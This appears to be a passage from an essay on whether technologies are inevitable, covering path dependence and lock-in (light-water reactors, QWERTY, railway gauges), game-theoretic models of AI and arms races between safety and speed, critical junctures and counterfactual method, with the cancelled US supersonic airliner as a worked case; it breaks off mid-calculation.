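Small events decide the outcome only when the benefit of following others is large compared with people's own preferences. If 60% of users prefer A and each earlier user adds 0.5 to a technology's value, B still wins about 12% of the time. If each earlier user adds only 0.1, a technology needs a lead of 21 users to lock in, and B wins about once in 5,000 tries.

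The winner in this example isn't a bad choice, because half the users get their favourite whichever technology wins. A bad outcome requires the two technologies to improve at different rates. Suppose everyone initially values A at 10 and B at 8, and each earlier user adds 0.5 to the value of A but 1 to the value of B. The first person chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and nobody ever chooses B. Yet if the first five users had chosen B, it would have been better than A for everyone who came after them.

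Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, is the clearest real case. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article, explains that a gauge is worth more to a railway when more of the connecting lines use it. Jedlička reports that the United States had more than twenty gauges before the Civil War and thinks the Union's victory sped up the adoption of one standard. Parliament settled Britain's "gauge war" with a law in 1846. The war and the law were not much like chance events, and historians can often name the people responsible for the small events that Arthur treats as random because they lie outside his model.

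### The submarine in the power station

Page, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, counts more than 13,000 citations of Arthur's 1989 paper. Well-documented cases of lock-in are much rarer. One of the best known comes from the economist Robin Cowan's 1990 study of nuclear reactors.

Most power reactors need a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split uranium more readily, and a coolant to carry away the heat. A light-water reactor uses ordinary water for both. Ordinary water also absorbs some of the neutrons, so the fuel needs more uranium-235 than natural uranium contains. Britain and Canada built reactors that can run on natural uranium because they use graphite or heavy water, which contains deuterium, as the moderator.

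Cowan traced the dominance of light-water reactors in the world market, despite many people considering them inferior, back to submarines. The US Navy wanted a compact reactor quickly, and the officer in charge, Hyman Rickover, developed one that used light water. It powered the *Nautilus* in 1955. The American government also wanted a civilian power station soon, largely for prestige, so it gave the job to Rickover's group, which adapted a naval design. The station opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957. Subsidies followed in the United States and Europe, and in the 1960s General Electric and Westinghouse sold complete light-water plants at fixed prices and lost money on them. By the time other designs were ready for the market, the builders of light-water reactors had years of experience and many customers.

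The later part of this story closely resembles Arthur's model, but the Navy's choice was hardly random, because a compact reactor suits a submarine. The choice was accidental only in relation to the needs of power companies, which have room for larger reactors. Light water also had an advantage that Rickover did not create, because the United States already had enrichment plants, built for bombs, that could help to fuel it. The lock-in was also incomplete, since Canada kept its heavy-water design and exported it.

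Cowan could not show that another design would have produced cheaper or safer electricity, because no country built heavy-water or graphite reactors on the same scale as light-water reactors. His history does support the claim that one early customer had enough influence to tip the world market toward one design. That claim concerns the form nuclear power took, and some kind of nuclear power was coming in any case.

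The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that inferior technologies often win in this way. They are best known for disputing the example of the QWERTY keyboard, which the economist Paul David described in 1985 as a poor design that typists were stuck with. They found only weak evidence that its rival, the Dvorak keyboard, was better. August Dvorak himself seems to have been involved in the most favourable trial, a US Navy study, and a government test in 1956 found no advantage that justified retraining typists.

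Liebowitz and Margolis also argued that if a better technology is worth more than the cost of switching, someone can make money by organising the switch, for example by selling cheaply to the first users. If nobody does, they reasoned, either the alternative isn't much better or nobody knows that it is. They therefore wanted proof that people could have recognised the better option at the time and that switching would have paid, and they found hardly any cases that met this standard. The railways give their argument some support. In 1886 the railway companies of the American South, which used a wider gauge, moved one rail a few inches closer to the other along more than 11,000 miles of track, most of it in two days.

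David replied that path dependence means only that the outcome depends on its history, and that the outcome may be perfectly good. He was right, and that is enough to deny that the path was fixed. The claim that the world chose the *wrong* reactor has to meet the stricter standard, and Cowan's evidence does not meet it. But the argument about profit is weakest for reactors, because a prototype is very expensive, the important early buyer is a government, and the benefits of a better design may go to other companies decades later.

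### Predictions that help to make themselves true

Arthur noted in 1989 that expectations can make lock-in worse, because people who expect a technology to win have a reason to adopt it now. Constructivists go further and argue that calling an outcome inevitable helps cause it.

MacKenzie's example is Moore's law, which chip makers planned their investments to keep up with. In the 1990s they began to publish this expectation in roadmaps, which set out how small the features on a chip should be up to 15 years ahead, so that the suppliers of lenses, light sources and chemicals would all be ready at the same time. The roadmaps showed targets in red if nobody yet knew how to meet them.

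Belief was clearly not the whole explanation, and MacKenzie does not claim it was. Smaller transistors were also faster and cheaper for a long time, so each step paid for itself. Confidence alone was not enough to make supersonic air travel common. Governments and manufacturers planned for it with similar confidence in the 1960s, but nearly all passengers still fly below the speed of sound. Nobody can say how many years the target added or saved, because there was no chip industry without a target to compare against.

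Dotson (2015), in *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities*, describes a similar cycle in politics. When people ask only how to adapt to technology, it develops without public direction, which confirms their belief that it follows its own logic. His example is the word "agribusiness", which powerful people in the mid-twentieth-century United States used to present large-scale industrial farming as the next stage of progress. Dotson says this language was one factor in the shift of farm policy towards corporate subsidies. He is right to keep the claim modest, since the companies that gained from the subsidies would have wanted them whatever industrial farming was called.

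Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, apply the idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence across a range of tasks. They compare the arguments of "transformationalists", who expect AGI to change society profoundly, with those of sceptics. They find that the two sides divide over questions that knowledge of today's systems cannot settle:

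- Can intelligence exist outside biology, and would people recognise it?
- How far ahead can anyone sensibly forecast technology?
- Will innovation speed up, continue steadily or stagnate?

The sceptics' methods are also open to criticism. In 2005 Theodore Modis, who objects to exponential forecasts, fitted an S-shaped curve to internet use and expected use to level off at about 72%. Use in the United States has since passed 90%.

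The computer scientist Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that people would stop at nothing to build superintelligent machines first. Fisher and Severini discuss this race at the end of their paper, concluding that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors have come to believe it is.

This can happen in principle. Suppose a company loses 100 if it stays out of the race to build AGI and a rival builds it, and joining the race costs 20. The company should join if it thinks the chance that the rival will build AGI is more than 20%. If two companies each put that chance at 10%, both stay out, but if each puts it at 30%, both join and each turns out to have been right to worry about the other. But suppose building AGI also earns 50, whatever the rival does. Then both companies build it even if each is certain the other won't. The founders of Mechanize, who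 expect enormous gains from automating work, describe something like this second case.

Fisher and Severini analyse arguments. They do not test which case is the real one, and they have no measure of what companies believed before they invested. Belief and investment could also rise together because the models keep getting better. The 1939 letter to Roosevelt about German interest in uranium is firmer evidence that fear of a rival can start a programme.

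In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) looked for the belief among legislators. She studied about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She chose early hearings because Langdon Winner argued that choice is widest when a technology first appears, before money and habit make it hard to change. She grouped passages of about three lines by theme and found three ideas that industry witnesses often expressed and senators shared: AI will bring tremendous benefits, it is inevitable, and American companies must lead it.

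She quotes several remarks that suggest AI development is inevitable. William Dally of the chip maker Nvidia told the senators, "The AI genie is already out of the bottle," and Senator Cory Booker used the same metaphor. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a proposed pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen." Two of the expert witnesses, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed the letter that called for the pause.

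Leach argues that industry's view shaped how senators understood their own role, but her evidence shows only that the two groups talked alike. Senator Booker spoke of the genie at the first hearing and the witness Dally at the third, so Booker did not get the phrase from Dally. Leach does not report how often each idea came up, and her figures for the number of witnesses vary (21 in one place, 16 in another), so it is hard to judge how far industry dominated. She also reads inevitability into testimony by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, though she acknowledges that he never stated it.

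Altman himself proposed at the first hearing that a government agency should license the most capable models. Senator Blumenthal dismissed the pause as unrealistic but still wanted to control the technology. Less than two months later, in September 2023, he and the Republican senator Josh Hawley published a plan for an independent body to license such models. Congress did not enact it.

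## The view that competition selects which technologies are built

A group can be free to refuse a technology and still be displaced by neighbours who adopt it. Farming is an early example. Skeletons suggest that many early farmers were shorter and less healthy than the foragers before them. But farming a valley feeds far more people than hunting in it, so farmers could outnumber foragers and take the good land. Some groups refused to farm, but most of their land ended up under crops anyway.

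On this view, competition rewards those who adopt a powerful technology and weakens or removes those who do not. The view falls between determinism and constructivism. People do choose, as constructivists say, but the outcome looks determined in the long run because few of those who chose differently are left.

### Dafoe's mechanism

Allan Dafoe argued that military and economic competition forces societies and their technologies onto particular paths, a view he called "military–economic adaptationism". He treated it as a special case of a broader theory, in which people try many combinations of machines and social arrangements and the environment determines which ones last. The result looks like determinism when that environment is mainly war and trade, and like the histories that constructivists write when it is mainly the tastes of cyclists or the budget of an air force.

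Competition takes time to select a practice. Suppose 1% of the world's power belongs to states with a practice that makes them grow 1% a year faster than the rest. After ten years they have 1.1% of the total, and after a century still less than 3%. After 500 years they have 59%, and after 1,000 years more than 99%. Anyone studying a single decade would conclude that states were free to adopt the practice or not. With an advantage of 50% a year, though, these states would have 97% after 20 years. How long other states can go without the practice therefore depends on how large an advantage it gives.

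Competitive selection also works better on large groups than on small ones. Among fifty rival states, one will probably try a useful weapon even if most dislike it, and the others then have to respond. A single laboratory or ministry is more sheltered from competition. The US Navy could do without highly accurate missiles for decades because no enemy was sinking its submarines and the rest of the American arsenal protected it. Rivals can also agree to stop competing, as light-bulb makers did when they limited the life of their bulbs.

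Selection favours whatever helps a group survive and expand, which may not make its members better off. Early farmers, for example, may have been hungrier than the foragers they displaced.

Drago complains that nothing could prove the Mechanize founders wrong. The same complaint applies to this theory unless its supporters say beforehand what the advantage is and who should feel the pressure.

### Copying the winner

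In 1979 the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that competition makes states more alike, because they copy the military innovations of the most capable among them. Copying does not require a state to be conquered, so it can work in years, while conquest might take generations.

Waltz's example was Prussia, which beat Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71. Prussia had a general staff, a permanent body of officers who planned campaigns in peacetime. The main continental powers and Japan soon copied it. Britain and the United States did not, Waltz said, because they were outside the immediate arena of competition. The Channel and a large navy protected Britain, and an ocean separated the United States from the European powers.

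Both countries created general staffs in the early twentieth century, so their distance from the competition let them wait about thirty years. But both armies adopted Prussian-style spiked dress helmets within about a decade of the war. The helmets are a small problem for Waltz, because they suggest that states imitate a winner without knowing what made it win. Rivalry can therefore spread a technology that gives little advantage.

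### A model of a race

Competition may also affect how carefully people build a technology. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

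A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by D. How safe can the leader afford to be?

1. If the leader chooses safety s and wins, the second team gets 1 − e with probability s. Its expected payoff is s(1 − e).
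2. To overtake, the second team has to make up the gap D by taking fewer precautions than the leader. Its safety must be below s − D, so its expected payoff from winning is just under s − D.
3. It will overtake if s − D is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e.

The leader's safety can therefore be at most D/e, or 1 if D/e is greater than 1, which matches the paper's result. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.2, the leader can be completely safe. With the same lead but enmity of 0.8, its safety can be only 0.25, which means a 75% chance of disaster. If it chose 0.5 instead, the second team could expect a payoff of 0.1 from letting it win and nearly 0.3 from overtaking.

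Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for the average risk when capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and some maximum. Teams may know everyone's capabilities, only their own, or none at all. With a maximum of 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
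| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous here, largely because the top two are likely to be closer together. More information also makes it more dangerous, because two teams that know they are level both have a strong reason to cut safety, while a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting safety will help. But when teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams reduce the danger slightly, because only weak teams gamble and they are less likely to win. And when both enmity and the spread of capabilities are low, it can be safer for every team to know everything.

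Most importantly, no team in the model can refuse to race, so the model cannot be used to predict whether the technology will be built, only how carefully the winner will build it. The team with the best score always wins, so luck plays no part, and a loser's accidents do no harm. Each team chooses once and cannot respond to what the others do. The paper acknowledges some of this in a footnote and suggests adding uncertain information, different levels of enmity and a process that unfolds over time.

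### What later models change

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

where e is now the usual mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 77% if m is 6 and 99.8% if m is 30. As m grows without limit, the result becomes D/e again. When luck matters a lot, cutting safety buys little, so states are more careful.

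This also changes the finding about information. In the main example, if m is above about 6, it is more dangerous for states to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own. If m is lower, it is safer. Some states learn that they are level and race harder, while others learn that they are far apart and ease off. When luck plays a large enough part in the race, the easing off has the larger effect.

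Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a lagging state that is weak or only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report a related finding from Stafford's group that a wider gap raises the risk when enmity is high, whereas in the 2013 model a bigger lead never raises it.

A rival might also leave the race. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) describes work by Stafford and Trager in which the leader shares some of its technology if the rival drops out, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers civilian nuclear technology to states that give up weapons. The leader has a reason to offer this deal if the rival is not too close behind.

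Companies can race even when racing leaves them worse off. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In this model, once the market passes a critical size, firms race even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. The paper followed calls by Amodei and other heads of AI companies for a slower pace. In the model, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, below 1. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. "Pacing" means keeping level with safety research.

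A firm's profits rise with its own capability at rate α and fall with its rival's at a smaller rate β. If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). But a firm that slows down alone, while its rival races, gives up (1 − g)α of growth. Those two quantities are the boundaries between three cases:

- If the risk from racing is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, because even together they would gain nothing by slowing down.
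- If it is between the two, both firms racing and both firms pacing are stable outcomes.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, racing whatever the other firm does is no longer stable, but pacing is.

In their example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1, and the risk of 0.9 falls in the middle case between them. Two evenly matched firms that pace permanently each earn 0.40 per unit of their current profit rate, compared with 0.345 if both race. But a firm with a small lead earns only 0.340 if it slows down until its rival catches up and then races again, so it prefers to race from the start. Both firms would be better off if both paced, but neither can bring that about alone. Belief in a race can therefore help to create one, as Fisher and Severini argued, but only in the middle case, and nobody knows the real values of these quantities.

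Hidden progress makes pacing harder. If a rival sees a firm's progress only after release, the firm can race secretly during the delay and keep its lead even after the rival finds out and races too. In the middle case, pacing then survives only if the delay is short enough, unless the risk is close to the upper boundary. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay. More information usually hurt in the 2013 model, but it helps here because these firms can respond to what they learn.

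*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) considers a choice for governments between pausing completely and racing with a 15% risk of catastrophe. It assumes that losing control over AI would harm both sides, and that this harm can be greater than the value of winning. On that assumption, a selfish government may prefer a moratorium.

These results come from assumptions, but an experiment with people provides some evidence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants often chose unsafe development even when it put them at considerable risk. Their general attitude to risk, measured separately, did not predict their choices well, and unsafe choices could spread as players responded to one another. This is weak evidence about what governments would do, because a player in an experiment has much less to lose, but it suggests that replacing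 reckless leaders with cautious ones might not be enough to prevent unsafe development.

### When competition narrows a decision

Taken together, the mechanism and the models suggest five conditions under which rivalry leaves the people in charge with less room:

- Whoever has the technology first gains a large advantage. This is much of what enmity stands for in the race model, since e is the cost of coming second.
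- There are several capable rivals. One might fail or agree to stop, but a group is harder to restrain. *To regulate or not* (2019) makes this point about AI teams, because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe team, which then wins. If each team has a 10% chance of being unsafe, at least one will be in 19% of pairs and 65% of groups of ten.
- Nobody can see how far a rival has got.
- Catching up is slow, so a state or company cannot safely wait until a rival succeeds.
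- The advantage lasts after others have caught up, for example because the leader used the time to win territory or customers.

The last three interact. Suppose a rival needs five years to build a weapon, a state needs six, and the state loses 10 for each year in which only the rival has the weapon. If the state starts as soon as it sees the rival start, it is exposed for one year and loses 10. If it learns of the project only from the first test, it is exposed for six years and loses 60. Starting a programme now at a cost of 30 is not worthwhile in the first case. In the second, it is worthwhile if the chance that the rival will build the weapon is above 50%. If the rival could also use even a short lead to permanently take something worth 100, starting now would be worthwhile in both cases, even if the rival were much less likely to build the weapon.

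People can change some of these conditions. Inspections make progress visible, and sharing a technology reduces the disadvantage of coming second. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that cyberattacks on a leading AI developer, or the threat of them, could make a big lead hard to achieve, though they add that better security might prevent this. Racing can also make the conditions worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that a race would promote secrecy and make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research.

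### Misjudged races

Governments often make these decisions knowing little about what their rivals are doing. In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the dangers of a race for AI from the dangers of talking about one. They argued that the talk alone could make states too suspicious to cooperate on safety, and could start a race.

Countries can badly misjudge a rival's progress, as the United States did in the "missile gap". In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. By 1961, when the Americans learned the truth, the Soviet Union had four and the United States had 40. The United States had also started its wartime bomb project partly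 because it feared a German bomb, which Germany never built. President Truman's 1950 decision on the hydrogen bomb depended on a guess about what the Soviet Union could do.

A defender of the selection view can rightly reply that, at the moment of decision, a false belief in a rival puts as much pressure on a government as a true one. But Dafoe's mechanism also requires real rivals that can conquer others or take their markets. If the rival was imaginary, better intelligence could have left the government free to choose differently, so the outcome was less determined than it seemed to those involved.

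However, better intelligence does not always have this effect. The United States had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles by 1965, four years after it discovered its mistake. The momentum Hughes described may be part of the reason, since the factories and contracts already existed. Accurate information can even speed up a race. Before October 1957 the Americans underestimated the Soviet satellite programme, and President Eisenhower gave speed a low priority in their own. He learned of the error when Sputnik was launched that month, and the first American satellite was in orbit within four months.

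### Inventing and spreading

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding questions whether coming first is worth so much. In a 2024 book, he argued that the countries that gain most from a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, are the ones that spread it through their whole economy. That takes decades and depends more on training many ordinary engineers than on having the best inventors.

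Germany led the world in synthetic dyes and other chemicals before the First World War, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes much of the American rise to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through American industry, helped by a large supply of mechanical engineers. In the 1980s many Americans expected Japan to overtake them because it was winning in memory chips and consumer electronics. Ding argues that it did not because computers spread more widely through the American economy than through Japan's.

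If he is right, the first and last of the five conditions are weaker for economic technologies than people in a race tend to assume. A country can let another invent a technology and still benefit more from it. But a history of a few great powers is also consistent with other explanations, such as the United States having abundant land and a much larger population than Germany or Japan.

Ding's argument is compatible with selection by competition, because countries that fail to spread a useful technology still fall behind. If Ding is right, competition favours the countries that spread a technology well, and governments have more time. The argument applies much less to weapons. A state can benefit from atomic bombs without spreading them through its economy, and a few may be enough to frighten a rival that has none. Whether the argument applies to AI depends on how AI gives a country an advantage.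 If AI helps mainly by making ordinary firms more productive, Ding's history is a good guide. But if the first developer could use its AI to build better AI faster than rivals could copy it, a short lead might become a lasting one.

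## How historians and political scientists recognise a real choice

Before a government builds a weapon or a company trains a model, somebody has to approve it. Sometimes that person could refuse and change what follows. In other cases the approval is a formality, or a refusal would last only six months before a successor gave in.

Political scientists call a period of unusual openness a critical juncture. *The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen, 2007) defines it as a relatively short period with "a substantially heightened probability that agents' choices will affect the outcome of interest". "Short" means short compared with how long the effects last. A decade can be a critical juncture for an outcome a century later, but not for one the following year. Researchers also have to specify the outcome, because a crisis can remake a country's political parties without changing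 its form of government. Similarly, one month can decide who has a weapon first without affecting whether anyone has it.

Capoccia and Kelemen argue that economists' models of lock-in leave out power. Arthur, for example, imagined drivers on an island who settle on one side of the road through many small chance events. Capoccia and Kelemen reply that in Paris an official rule made traffic keep right in 1794, and that Napoleon's conquests spread the rule across much of Europe. They therefore look first for decisions by influential people, and only then for luck.

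They also argue that a critical juncture can end without any change. If people could have made a change, seriously considered it and then rejected it, the period was still critical. Capoccia had earlier compared European democracies that collapsed between the world wars with others that went through a crisis and survived. If he had studied only the collapses, he could not have told which decisions affected whether a democracy survived. Similarly, a decision to continue developing a technology deserves as much attention as a decision to cancel it.

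To compare junctures, Capoccia and Kelemen suggest a score:

(P₂ − P₁) / (1 − ln P₂) × ln(T₂ / T₁)

P₁ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and P₂ is its probability afterwards. T₁ is the length of the juncture, and T₂ is the time from its end to the outcome. A one-month crisis that raises the probability of an outcome from 10% to 60%, ten years before it happens, scores about 1.6. A one-hour meeting that raises the probability from 90% to 95%, ten hours before the outcome, scores about 0.1. Nobody has real values for these probabilities, and the two political scientists don't want historians to calculate scores. But the formula helps explain why the last meeting before a decision is often not the critical juncture.

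### Rules for imagining what did not happen

Calling a decision important implies that a different decision would have led to a different outcome, which nobody can observe. The historian E. H. Carr dismissed such speculation as a parlour game. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, accepts that people tend to pick counterfactuals that suit them, but thinks rules can help. Tetlock and Belkin drew up the first systematic set of rules in 1996, and Levy revised it.

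The best-known rule for counterfactuals is to change as little of history as possible. The plot to kill Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914 very nearly failed, so imagining his survival requires only a small change. Imagining a democratic Soviet Union in 1945 breaks the rule, because whatever made it democratic would have changed much else, and nobody could tell which of those changes had prevented the Cold War. A counterfactual's assumptions must also be consistent with each other. The economic historian Robert Fogel estimated how the American economy would have grown without railways, and assumed that motor vehicles would have been developed sooner to replace them. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that a society able to build cars could also have built railways.

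The people in a counterfactual can know only what they knew at the time, unless it includes an explanation of how they learned more. Levy would allow an option that leaders overlooked by accident, perhaps because a message never arrived, but not one they ignored because they thought its drawbacks were too great, since they would presumably have ignored it again.

A counterfactual should then set out each step between the change and the result. Each added step makes the whole story less likely. If each of five steps has an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole story has a 33% chance. The steps must also include how other people would have reacted. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow argued that if the archduke had lived, the growth of Russian power would have forced Germany to adopt a defensive strategy by 1917, which would have made war much less likely. Levy answers that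 German leaders would have seen this coming and had a strong reason to fight before it happened.

Levy uses the term "redirecting counterfactual" for an event that puts history back on its old course. Many accounts treat the Vietcong attack on the American base at Pleiku in 1965 as an important cause of American escalation in Vietnam. But McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser at the time, compared such attacks to streetcars, because if you missed one, another would be along shortly.

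Finally, anyone who proposes an alternative history should say what evidence would count against it. The political scientist Frank Harvey tested the common belief that the United States would not have invaded Iraq in 2003 if Al Gore had won the 2000 presidential election. He checked it against Gore's beliefs, those of his likely advisers, and the failures of American intelligence, and concluded that Gore would probably have invaded too. Other scholars dispute his conclusion, but they know which evidence to argue about. The example also matters because a close call does not always have large consequences. If Harvey is right, a few hundred votes in Florida could have changed the president without preventing the war.

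### Knowing how the story ended

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it has happened. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth demonstrated it in 1975. They had asked students to estimate the chances of various results of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them to recall their estimates. When students believed an event had occurred, they tended to remember giving it a higher chance than they had. Levy notes that people came to see the end of the Cold War as bound to happen, although many had thought it very improbable. Working through counterfactuals reduces the bias somewhat.

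The surviving records can make this worse. A project that goes ahead leaves factories, budgets and engineers' memoirs, while the case against it may leave only one memorandum. The historian Niall Ferguson would consider only alternatives that people wrote down at the time. Levy finds this too strict, because people do not write everything down and some papers disappear. Capoccia and Kelemen think there may be as much evidence about rejected options as about adopted ones. They are probably right about parliaments, which publish their debates. This is less likely to hold for secret programmes, and even open programmes can have secret reviews. In 1969 a panel under the physicist Richard Garwin advised Nixon to end the American supersonic airliner programme, and his administration withheld the report until after Congress had made its decision.

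### Four tests and a supersonic airliner

The definition of a critical juncture and the rules for counterfactuals can be boiled down to four tests of a real choice:

- Someone had put an alternative on the table at the time.
- The people deciding had the authority to take it.
- It was feasible, given the technology, the money and the likely response of others.
- The difference would have lasted long enough to matter.

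The supersonic airliner is a good case to try them on because Congress stopped it. Primack and von Hippel (1974), in *The Supersonic Transport*, trace the project from 1963, when President Kennedy committed the government to it. The aircraft industry and the federal aviation agencies regarded supersonic travel as the next inevitable advance. They also feared losing the market to a Soviet aircraft or to Concorde, which Britain and France were developing together.

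Kennedy's proposal listed three dangers that might justify redirecting or ending the project, and all three came about: unsolved technical problems, poor economics, and too much disturbance from the sonic boom, the explosive noise a supersonic aircraft makes along its whole path. Boeing won the contract with a design whose wings swung back in flight, then found the machinery was too heavy. The replacement design weighed 750,000 pounds, more than twice the original target, and its boom would have been louder. The government had already tested the public's tolerance in 1964 by exposing Oklahoma City to eight booms a day for five months. More than 15,000 people complained, even though these booms were weaker than the new aircraft's would have been.

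Nixon continued the project in September 1969 anyway. The House of Representatives approved its funding in May 1970 by only 176 to 172. The Senate rejected the funding that December by 52 to 41, but a compromise kept the project going until March 1971. Voteview, a database of congressional votes, lists the votes that followed.

| Date in 1971 | Chamber | Decision | Votes | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
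| 18 March | House | Struck out the money | 217–204 | Voteview, House vote 14 |
| 18 March | House | Confirmed this | 215–204 | Voteview, House vote 15 |
| 24 March | Senate | Refused to restore the money | 51–46 | Voteview, Senate vote 23 |
| 12 May | House | Voted to continue after all | 201–195 | Voteview, House vote 51 |
| 19 May | Senate | Struck out the money again | 58–37 | Voteview, Senate vote 54 |
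| 29 July | House | Agreed on funds to close the project | 307–99 | Voteview, House vote 144 |

The March vote in the House was on $134 million for prototypes, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *1971 Scorecard Vote* (1971). Primack and von Hippel say that the government had already spent nearly $1 billion. A member of the House who had previously supported the project put the public's entire stake at $1.3 billion in the Congressional Record (1971).

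The decision passes the first three tests easily. Both options were under consideration, and Congress had the authority to choose because it controlled the money. Continuing was feasible, since Boeing was working on a prototype and the Concorde and Soviet prototypes had already flown. Stopping was also feasible, though it eliminated thousands of jobs. A few different votes would have changed the result. If seven members of the House majority had switched on the first vote, the amendment would have failed. If three senators had switched the following week, the Senate would have restored the money and the two chambers would have had to negotiate.

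The House changed its mind in May, which could have revived the project, but the Senate's majority against it had grown from 5 to 21. By then Boeing had laid off more than 5,000 workers, broken up its design team and closed the factory, Time magazine reported. The administration hinted that it might look for private capital, according to the Harvard Crimson's *Senate Defeats SST*. No American manufacturer has put a supersonic airliner into service since.

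The fourth test is much harder to pass. Concorde, which the British and French governments paid to develop, entered service in 1976, but only 14 ever flew for airlines, all for British Airways and Air France. The American aircraft would have had similar problems. It would have burned about twice as much fuel per seat-mile as a Boeing 747, according to testimony that Primack and von Hippel quote, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled less than three years after the vote. The US government also banned civil aircraft from making sonic booms over land, which removed much of the potential market. If Congress had kept paying, the programme would probably have produced some prototypes and perhaps a small, heavily subsidised fleet, and most passengers would still be crossing the Atlantic below the speed of sound.

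The vote made a lasting difference to Boeing's workers and to taxpayers, but probably very little to how people travel, because it is hard to see how airlines could have made money from an aircraft with those fuel costs. That conclusion isn't certain. The American airliner would have had around 300 seats, about three times as many as Concorde, and airlines had ordered 122 of them, by HistoryLink's count. A government that had built the aircraft might also have been less willing to ban it from flying over land. The ban owed a lot to William Shurcliff, a physicist who campaigned against the sonic boom from his home in the evenings.

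Nixon's decision of 1969 is harder to classify. He had an alternative, the authority to choose it, and a panel urging him to do so, which suggests a critical juncture that ended without change. But Primack and von Hippel conclude that almost nobody responsible for reviewing the project was willing to seriously consider ending it. If they are right, the alternative was written down but was hardly a real option. They also think Congress might have cancelled the project between 1964 and 1968 if competent critics had been able to make themselves heard.

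### When the experts agree on the facts

More research may settle a disagreement about what a machine can do. But when experts agree on that and still disagree about whether to build it, the technical facts alone do not determine the decision. Historians can look for this second kind of disagreement in what advisers wrote at the time.

Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, reversed his position on a government subsidy, more out of loyalty than for engineering reasons. In March 1969 he wrote that the government should not subsidise a device with neither commercial appeal nor public acceptance. A year later he supported it. He still acknowledged the technical and environmental problems, but said he now shared the President's faith that American industry would solve them. He told a congressman that he was a soldier and would support the President's decision. The other members of the review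 committee who replied to a senator's inquiry said their views had not substantially changed.

The argument about the stratosphere was more technical. Russell Train, who chaired the President's Council on Environmental Quality, warned that water vapour from a fleet of 500 supersonic aircraft could destroy part of the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. In 1971 the chemist Harold Johnston argued that nitrogen oxides in the exhaust were the greater danger. Both sides could expect to learn who was right from better measurements and models.

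One way to tell the two kinds of dispute apart is to ask whether any finding would bring the sides together. The scientists who advised the US government on the superbomb in 1949, for example, shared a technical assessment but differed over whether to renounce the weapon unconditionally.

The distinction is not always clear. DuBridge's faith in industry was also a forecast about engineering, and people who want a project for other reasons have an incentive to make optimistic forecasts. Agreement on the facts also does not prove that a government had a real choice, since a rival may leave it few options whatever its experts recommend.

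### How long would the others have taken?

Competition makes the fourth test difficult, because a refusal may only hand the work to someone else. A simple calculation gives a feel for the size of the delay. Suppose n teams work independently and each succeeds at a constant rate of r per year. The chance that none has succeeded after t years is e^(−nrt), and the average wait for the first success is

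1 / (nr)

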